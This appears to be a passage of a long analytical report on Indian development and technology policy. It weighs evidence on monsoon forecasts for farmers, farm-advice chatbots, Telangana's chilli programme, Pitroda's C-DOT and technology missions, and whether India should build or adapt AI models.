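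The IMD's forecasts had mixed success. In late May it predicted 90% of normal rain for the season, plus or minus four percentage points, and the result was 87.4%. Its forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala was less accurate, as the monsoon came on 4 June, nine days later than predicted. Saha and colleagues argue that if a forecast for a whole coastline can be nine days out, the error for one field must be larger. Their warning is fair, but Kerala's date is a poor guide to the rest of India, so this error doesn't show how the new block forecasts performed. The IMD doesn't seem to have published a comparison of those forecasts with the actual dates.

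Even a perfect onset forecast would have helped only with dry spells in the first month or so, while many crops need water for three or four months. In June the agriculture minister named 111 high-priority districts where irrigation covers less than a quarter of the land, according to News On AIR's *Goverment says, it is preparing to help farmers* (2026). A farmer there who knew July would be dry could plant less, choose a hardier crop or look for other work, but could not water the field.

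### The trial in Telangana

The best evidence on how monsoon forecasts affect farmers comes from *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 they randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to three groups. They offered a forecast to 497 households in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to 248 households in 50 villages. The other 100 villages, with 495 households in the study, received neither.

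The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The institute uses a statistical method based on temperature and humidity in two distant regions, rather than one of the neural-network models of 2025. About 40 days ahead, it predicted a first burst of rain in mid-June, a dry spell from 20 to 29 June and continuous rain after that. The forecast was close to the pattern of an average year, and it proved accurate.

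The forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected the rains sooner and good news for those who had expected them later. The table compares each group with farmers in the untreated villages who had the same expectations. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| What farmers had expected | Land planted | Farm spending | Crop output | Farm profit |
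|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rains | −22% | −10%* | −25% | −$400* |
| Roughly the forecast date | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late rains | +21%* | +31% | +22%* | −$65* |

Farmers clearly responded to the forecast in the expected directions. Those who got good news were also 33% more likely to plant cash crops. But they earned no more from their farms. Floods in early July hit more than half the farmers in the study, and those who had planted more valuable crops had more to lose. Among farmers who escaped the floods, the good-news group's profits appear to have risen. Burlig and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive.

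Across all farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 93 cents a month, compared with $13.22 a month in the comparison villages. An index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant at the 5% level. The gains are small, but sending the forecast to another farmer costs very little.

Aitken and colleagues argue that profits in one season are the wrong measure, because a cautious farmer may plant a hardy crop that earns less in most years but saves the family in a drought. They would judge a forecast by whether it changes farmers' decisions. This measure is reasonable if farmers understand the forecast correctly. Otherwise a changed decision could just as well be a mistake, so trials over several seasons would be more convincing.

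The trial seems to be the source of a much bigger claim. In August 2026 newspapers reported, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), that AI forecasts had saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560 each. According to IANS (2026), some farmers increased their spending by as much as a third, while others had "net savings" of up to $560. The spending increase matches the trial's 31%, and the trial also measured net savings. If the trial is the source, the $560 is probably a change in some households' savings minus their debts, not extra income, and the forecast behind it was not AI in the sense that the 2025 programme's forecasts were. A press account on the website of EPIC India, a research institute linked to the University of Chicago, says the opposite of IANS, that farmers cut their costs by a third.

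### Advice by chatbot

The agriculture ministry launched Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that uses Bhashini's language technology, in September 2023. It mainly answers questions about PM-KISAN, which pays landholding farm families Rs 6,000 a year. A farmer might ask, for example, why a payment hasn't arrived. The ministry says the chatbot had handled more than 9.5 million queries in 11 languages by August 2025. This is routine use of AI in government, and a farmer who gets a missing instalment gains Rs 2,000. But the chatbot doesn't give farming advice, so it is unlikely to affect yields.

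Bharat-VISTAAR is more ambitious. The finance minister announced it in the February 2026 budget as a multilingual AI tool that would combine the government's farm databases with the official crop guides of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. That month Modi said it "aims to integrate AI" into advice on crops, soil and weather, according to PMIndia. He also said the dairy cooperative Amul was using AI to reach 3.6 million women farmers with advice in Gujarati on their cattle, but he gave no results for either project.

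Farmer.Chat comes from Digital Green, a non-profit that began by filming farmers' techniques to show to other farmers. By 2024, Farmer.Chat had answered more than 300,000 queries from over 15,000 users in India and three African countries, according to its developers. Digital Green says AI could cut the cost of advising a farmer from about $35, when an adviser visits, to 35 cents. This comparison is only useful if the AI's advice is as good as the adviser's.

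#### One question, step by step

Suppose a chilli grower in Odisha asks in Odia, by voice, what to spray because the leaves are curling. A typical system adds a search and a language model to the chain of speech recognition and translation that Bhashini uses. Each of the five steps can go wrong:

1. Speech recognition may mishear a rural accent or a local name for a pest.
2. A translation model puts the text into English, where "curling" may become "drying".
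3. A search program looks through a library of approved advice for the passages closest in meaning. It may pick a guide for another state, or an old one that recommends a pesticide the government has since banned.
4. A language model writes an answer from those passages. It may add a dose that isn't in them.
5. In the translation back into Odia, a slip between "per litre" and "per acre" could ruin the crop.

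If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The 95% is an assumption, and some mistakes are harmless, but the calculation shows that a good score on one step doesn't make the whole chain reliable.

A farmer's question may also be too vague. For example, thrips, mites and a virus can all curl chilli leaves, and no spray cures the virus. A human adviser would ask which way the leaves curl, or look at the plant. A chatbot can also ask this, or request a photograph, if its developers have built it to.

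Developers often check automatically whether an answer agrees with the passages the search found. This catches invented doses but not a wrong passage. A better test would have agronomists judge a random sample of real conversations, starting from the recordings. There seem to be no published results of this kind for the two government services.

#### Effects on yields and income

In 2019, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach reviewed studies of older phone services in Africa and India and found that digital advice raised yields by about 4% on average. Most of the services they reviewed sent texts or recorded messages. A chatbot can answer the farmer's own question, which may make its advice more useful, but it also makes errors that an agronomist would have removed from a recorded message. None of the three services seems to have a published randomised trial showing an effect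 on yields or income in India.

### Chilli farmers in Telangana

Telangana's Saagu Baagu programme is the best-known state example. The state government ran it with the World Economic Forum and Digital Green, starting in 2022 with about 7,000 chilli farmers in Khammam district. They received advice through a chatbot, AI-based quality tests for their crop, soil testing and a digital platform linking them to buyers. The Forum reported these gains:

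- 21% more chilli per acre;
- 9% less pesticide and 5% less fertiliser;
- 8% higher prices;
- about $800 more income per acre in each crop cycle, roughly double what farmers had earned.

The figures are at least consistent with one another. If yields rise by 21% and prices by 8%, revenue rises by about 31% (1.21 × 1.08 ≈ 1.31). That would double a farmer's profit if costs stayed the same and profit had been a little under a third of revenue.

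But participants reported the gains themselves, and the published accounts describe no randomly chosen comparison group. This matters a lot in Khammam because an invasive species of thrips devastated the chilli crop in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh in the 2021–22 season, just before the programme. Yields would probably have recovered the next year without AI. Chilli prices were also high in 2022 and 2023, before they collapsed. Even if the programme did raise incomes, the soil tests or the link to buyers may have helped more than the chatbot.

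The state then announced an expansion to 500,000 farmers growing five crops. It could have chosen at random which villages joined first and compared them with those still waiting, as the researchers did with the monsoon forecast in the same state.

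## Technology missions and products made for India

Pitroda wants a technology mission for the courts because he ran such missions in the 1980s and thinks they worked, though their results were mixed. C-DOT, the laboratory he cites, designed a cheap telephone exchange that suited Indian villages, but its large exchange for cities was more than four years late. The laboratory also played only a small part in creating the IT industry. Pitroda predicts that products made for India will serve the world, which has happened with some software but hardly with C-DOT's exchanges.

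### How C-DOT worked

In 1980 India had fewer than 2.5 million telephones for about 700 million people, and 97% of its villages had none. Pitroda had made his money in Chicago designing digital telephone exchanges, which connect a caller's line to the line they want to reach. In *Development, Democracy, and the Village Telephone* (Pitroda, 1993), he describes travelling to Delhi in 1981 to persuade Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that Indians could build their own exchanges. The smallest exchanges sold in America and Europe handled at least 4,000 lines, while an Indian village needed 100 or 200.

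The government founded C-DOT on 25 August 1984 and gave it 36 months and Rs 36 crore (roughly $30 million at the time) to develop a family of digital exchanges. By 1986 it had 425 employees with an average age of 25, most of whom, Pitroda says, had been ready to leave India. He kept bureaucrats away from them and invited the press in. C-DOT showed its products to the prime minister at a public event every year, according to Voice&Data's *The C-DoT Story*, the recollections of an official who worked with Pitroda.

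The main engineering problem was heat. Digital exchanges normally need air conditioning, which fails whenever a village loses power. C-DOT's engineers solved this in three ways:

- they chose low-power chips, which made the exchange slightly slower but cooler;
- they spread the circuits out;
- they sealed the cabinet against dust but made it larger than necessary, so that heat could rise to the cover and escape.

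The result was a metal box about three feet wide that cost around $8,000, or some $60 for each of its 128 lines.

### What C-DOT delivered

C-DOT installed the first rural exchange at Kittur, in Karnataka, in July 1986, well within the deadline. It licensed the design to dozens of manufacturers. Telecom officials set out in 1988 to install one exchange a day and were installing 25 a day by 1993. By 2003 C-DOT had supplied about 45,000 exchanges of all sizes, according to *Journey*, a timeline on its website.

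Pitroda reports that bank deposits in one Karnataka town of 5,000 people rose by 80% in the six months after it got a 100-line telephone exchange. He gives no figures for a similar town without an exchange, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the telephones caused.

The 10,000-line exchange for cities was due in August 1987, but C-DOT did not complete it until December 1991. Voice&Data attributes the delay to the growing complexity of the software, the difficulty of connecting it to a working network, and competition from foreign suppliers.

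C-DOT also did little to shorten the queue for telephones. In *Re-imagining the Indian state*, an academic history of Indian telecom policy, Agur (2018) writes that India still had barely five million telephones at the end of the 1980s. He credits C-DOT with "some relief" but thinks the most important change was the reforms of the 1990s, which let private companies run mobile networks. He also says Pitroda opposed a 1987 plan for a mobile network in Mumbai. That looks like a mistake now, although mobile phones were then so expensive that the network would have served only the rich for years.

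In 1993 Pitroda predicted that almost all of India's 600,000 villages would have a telephone by about the turn of the century. Around 300,000 had one in 1998, far short of his forecast but up from about 27,000 ten years earlier.

The laboratory's close ties to Rajiv Gandhi, who succeeded his mother as prime minister in 1984, became a liability when he lost the 1989 election. The new telecom minister regarded C-DOT as Gandhi's pet project, according to *CDOT* (2006), a blog post by one of its former engineers. Pitroda was accused of corruption, but he says the state auditor found no evidence of it. C-DOT survived and has since developed the core of an Indian-built 4G network, according to Voice&Data's *C-DOT*.

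### What the missions achieved

Rajiv Gandhi made Pitroda his adviser on technology missions in 1987. Pitroda counts six missions, but *Technology Missions* (Parliament of India, 1990), the government's answer to an MP's question, lists a seventh, on degraded land. The targets below come from that answer and Pitroda's 1993 article, and the results are as the government reported them.

| Mission | Main target | Official result by April 1990 |
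|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Safe water for 137,155 "problem villages" | All but about 6,400 covered "fully or partially" |
| Immunisation | 20 million children and 20 million pregnant women a year | Coverage for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus up from 41% to 72% |
| Literacy | Teach 80 million adults to read by 1995 | Programme launched |
| Oilseeds | Lower imports of cooking oil | Imports down from 1.82 to 0.37 million tonnes in a year |
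| Telecom | Better service and access | Monthly faults per 100 telephones down from 35 to 16 |
| Dairy | Milk output up from 44 to 61 million tonnes in eight years | District plans in preparation |
| Wasteland | Slow land degradation and deforestation | None given |

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (1991), the state auditor, found that 118,163 villages had only partial coverage in March 1990, including some that were partially covered before the mission. Officials did not know how much drinkable water each person was getting. They had set up 33 of 100 planned testing laboratories and 6 of 130 plants to remove fluoride, which damages teeth and bones. They had not evaluated the pilot projects.

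Seven years later, 62,000 rural settlements still had no water source, and 2,811 treatment plants were out of order, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (1998). By then the literacy campaign had taught 44.8 million people to read, 38% of its target. The water mission did help eliminate guinea worm, a parasite people catch from infected water. India recorded its last case in 1996.

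Immunisation was probably the biggest success, though the official figures look too high. In 1992–93 the first National Family Health Survey, based on interviews with families, found that 52% of one-year-olds had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

The fall in cooking-oil imports is less impressive than it looks because 1987 was a severe drought year and 1988 had an excellent monsoon. India now imports about 16 million tonnes of cooking oil a year, more than half of what it consumes. Milk output passed the 61-million-tonne target in the mid-1990s, but dairy cooperatives had been raising output since long before the mission.

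The government had appointed a council to check officials' claims independently, but its members were unpaid and could only advise, according to the Parliament of India (1990). In *Technology Missions*, an extract from his 2015 memoir, Pitroda answers critics who said the missions succeeded only 60 or 70% of the time. He says he never aimed for complete success and cared more about creating better ways of working. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but people who depend on a public service, such as litigants waiting for a case to end, would still want to know whether it had worked.

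### Checking his figures

Pitroda told IANS that the work at C-DOT and "CDAT" was "45 years ago". C-DOT was 42 years old that week, so he was probably counting from his first visit to Delhi in 1981. By "CDAT" he most likely meant C-DAC, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, and either misspoke or was misheard by the reporter. The government founded it in 1988 to build supercomputers after the United States refused to sell India one of its best.

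Pitroda's figure of seven million IT jobs is about a million too high. Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26* reports that the industry association Nasscom put the number of employees at 5.95 million for the financial year ending in March 2026. This count is already broad, since Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) includes outsourced office work, engineering services and hardware in the industry.

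Pitroda's claim that IT lifted seven million families out of poverty assumes that every employee came from a different poor family. Most IT companies hire graduates, many of whom grew up in middle-class homes. IT workers also create jobs for drivers, builders and cooks, so the industry may still have helped millions of poor families, but the number of IT jobs doesn't measure how many.

### Whether C-DOT created the IT industry

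India's software exports began ten years before C-DOT. In 1974 the American computer maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, to send programmers to install software for a customer in the US. By 1980 India had 21 software exporters, according to Dossani's *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India* (2005). Exports grew from $25 million in 1984 to $105 million in 1990 and $5.3 billion in 2000.

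C-DOT was too small to explain this growth. If all 425 of its employees had moved to software exporters by 1990, they would have made up less than 7% of the exporters' 6,500 employees. By 2000 the exporters employed 162,000 people. None of the founders Dossani lists for the eight largest exporters of 2004 came from C-DOT. These founders had studied at Indian engineering colleges and at American universities such as Stanford and MIT.

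Government policy mattered more to the software industry than C-DOT did. Saxenian (2001), in *Bangalore*, calls the computer policy of 1984 and the software policy of 1986 "indispensable", and Mistree (2018) also dates the break with protectionism to Rajiv Gandhi's arrival. Dossani credits private firms, rather than the government, with starting the industry while policy was hostile, but agrees that it needed friendlier policies to mature. The 1991 reforms eased foreign exchange controls and devalued the rupee, which made Indian programmers cheaper for foreign customers.

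Pitroda has a better case in telecom equipment. C-DOT's orders supported more than 100 new parts makers, and its engineers later took their skills to Indian and foreign technology companies. Training some good engineers is a much smaller achievement than creating an IT industry of six million people, though a Deccan Herald article credits C-DOT with India's rise in IT.

### What a mission for the courts would need

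In his memoir, Pitroda recalls helping two senior officials whom Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had just dismissed over a vague presentation. He asked the one in charge of water how much a dog, a buffalo and a camel drink, and the official didn't know. The two soon worked out how many litres each person and animal needed, and Gandhi gave them their jobs back.

A mission needs a measurable target and one person who is accountable for the result and has enough control to achieve it. In the 1980s, each mission director reported to a minister but was accountable to Pitroda for the mission's goals, and Pitroda had the prime minister's support. Pitroda visited a different state every week and announced its targets to the press with the chief minister beside him, so that both of them would look bad if the state missed them.

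| Field | A possible target | Who controls the means |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cases decided for every 100 filed | Judges, with posts and money from governments |
| Schools | Share of Class 3 pupils who can read | Mostly the states |
| Healthcare | Cost of finding and treating a TB patient | Mostly the states, with central money and drugs |
| Farming | Error in local monsoon forecasts | The central government |

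Courts have the clearest numbers, but nobody in government can order a judge to finish a case. Even the chief justice of India doesn't run the district courts, which answer to the 25 High Courts. Pitroda's press conferences would be less effective with judges because they don't face voters. He admits he failed to extend the missions to housing, floods and droughts because he couldn't settle the political problems and disagreements among experts, and a courts mission would probably run into both.

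A narrower mission is more realistic. The Supreme Court and High Courts could agree to put tested transcription software in every district courtroom by a fixed date, with the government paying. This would be closer to C-DOT's task, which was to build a product to a specification, than to the water mission's, which was to change a service across the whole country. It would also need independent checks, because judges under pressure to close more cases could dismiss weakly argued ones too quickly, much as officials counted half-served villages as covered.

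The central government already has a mission for schools, NIPUN Bharat, which it launched in 2021. Its target is that by 2026–27 every child will be able to read and do basic arithmetic by the end of Class 3. The mission will almost certainly miss this target, because few rural Class 3 pupils could read a Class 2 text in 2024. The target is clear and measurable, but the states run most government schools and hire their teachers.

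TB is a better candidate because a national programme already provides free treatment. Monsoon forecasting probably suits a mission best, because the central government's weather office makes the forecasts and anyone with a rain gauge can check them. Raising farmers' incomes would be much harder, since that also depends on prices, irrigation and state governments.

### Whether products made for India sell abroad

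C-DOT planned from the start to export its rural exchange. Its first foreign order came from Vietnam in 1991, for 57 exchanges at a total of $65,000. By 2001 nine countries were using its technology, but C-DOT never became a major exporter. The Chinese company Huawei also sold exchanges to small towns and rural areas in its early years, and later became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. Pitroda was therefore right about the market, but Huawei took most of it.

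India's digital payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), has had more attention. It lets people send money between bank accounts by phone and handles more than 20 billion payments a month. Shops in France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates accept it, but mainly from Indian visitors and residents. The central banks of Namibia and Peru signed agreements in 2024 to build a similar system with Indian help. These agreements are stronger evidence of foreign demand because the systems would serve those countries' own citizens. But a country that wants such a system doesn't have to buy it from India. Brazil launched its own instant-payment system, Pix, in 2020.

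Engineers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bengaluru drew on the experience of Aadhaar, the identity number that nearly all Indians have, to write a free identity platform called MOSIP. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have used it for their national identity systems. This supports Pitroda's idea of technology for poor countries, although India gains more goodwill than money from free software.

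Among AI products, the best example is qXR, the software that screens for TB in India. Its Mumbai developer, Qure.ai, says health workers in more than 90 countries use its products. TB looks much the same on X-rays in Manila and Mumbai, and both cities are short of radiologists. Digital Green's farm chatbot also has users in Africa.

Language models are harder to export. A good Tamil model could serve Sri Lanka, and a Bengali one Bangladesh, but an Odia model has few users outside India. Pitroda's example of Latin American courts is weak, because they work in Spanish or Portuguese under different legal systems, and Brazil already builds its own tools. Indian developers might do better to export their methods, such as ways of recording speech cheaply for languages with little written text.

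### Home-built or foreign models

An Indian organisation that wants to use a language model can train one from scratch, download a foreign one and train it further on Indian data, or pay a foreign company for each use. Nandan Nilekani of Infosys argued in 2024 that India should leave the giant models to American companies. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, replied in 2025 that Indians needed to learn to train models as well.

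#### Cost and speed

Suppose an Indian laboratory rented 100,000 GPUs, about the number reported for GPT-6 Astra, for 90 days at the IndiaAI Mission's average price:

100,000 × 24 hours × 90 × Rs 115 = about Rs 2,500 crore

At that cost, one training run would use almost a quarter of the Mission's five-year budget, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. The actual cost would be higher because newer chips are more expensive. Adapting an existing model on 64 GPUs for two weeks would cost about Rs 25 lakh, a ten-thousandth as much. It would also be much quicker, while a copy of today's best model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

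Prabhu and Mathur, a former minister and a university head, therefore see little point in an Indian copy of GPT-6 Astra. They still want India to build its own models and data centres, but they would also fund decades of basic research into how the brain learns from so few examples. That research could bring huge benefits if it led to a much cheaper kind of AI, but it would not help litigants or farmers soon.

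An AI service with millions of users costs money for every answer it gives, on top of the cost of training. Business Today reports that at a conference in March 2026, Nilekani called for AI that is affordable in rupees rather than dollars and works in 22 Indian languages. For simple questions, a small model on a rented Indian machine can be cheaper than a large foreign model.

#### Language quality

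Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Older American models split Indian scripts into far more tokens than English, which made the models slow and expensive to use in Indian languages. In 2024 OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o, which cut a sample Gujarati sentence from 145 tokens to 33. Foreign companies can evidently improve how their models handle Indian languages when they see enough customers. They have less reason to do so for a tribal language with 50,000 speakers, so public money is probably better spent on such languages than on Hindi.

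In 2025 Sarvam adapted a model from the French company Mistral and reported an average gain of 20% on tests in Indian languages. It then trained from scratch the larger models it showed at the Delhi summit.

#### Dependence

A foreign company can cut off an Indian customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A court or hospital that depended on a model hosted by a foreign company could lose access in the same way, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker withdraws support. Training a model in India adds less protection than it seems to, because the chips are still foreign.

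Pitroda used both foreign and Indian technology in telecoms. Under him, the Telecom Commission replaced India's old long-distance exchanges with digital ones that Indian factories made under licence from a French company. C-DOT's own exchanges went to villages, for which nobody abroad made a suitable product. The same approach to AI would mean adapting foreign models for most purposes and building Indian ones where foreign models perform badly or losing access to them would be dangerous.

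### Do the best brains work on the problems of the rich?

Pitroda says that the world's best minds work for rich people "who really don't have problems to solve". This is an exaggeration, since rich people also have serious problems such as cancer, but researchers do tend to work where there is money. In 1990 an international commission estimated that only about 5% of the world's spending on health research went to the particular problems of developing countries, where 93% of preventable early deaths occurred. According to Down To Earth's *Hellocalling anywhere*, telecom had a similar gap, as industrialised countries designed little of their technology for poor ones.

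The usual reply is that general-purpose technology helps both. A model that writes software for a bank can also explain fractions to a child in Odisha, and its developers would never have raised the money to build it for the child alone. The monsoon forecasts of 2025 used weather models that Google and a European forecasting centre had built for the whole world. Pitroda himself learned to design exchanges at an American telephone company, then used that knowledge for Indian villages.

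General-purpose technology doesn't reach poor people automatically, though. Agur found that Indian telephone policy in the 1980s mostly served middle-class and richer people, despite the talk of telephones for the poor. The global weather models were of little use to Indian farmers until researchers adapted the forecasts to sowing. This work takes far fewer people than building a frontier model, but companies have little reason to fund it because small farmers can't pay much for a forecast.
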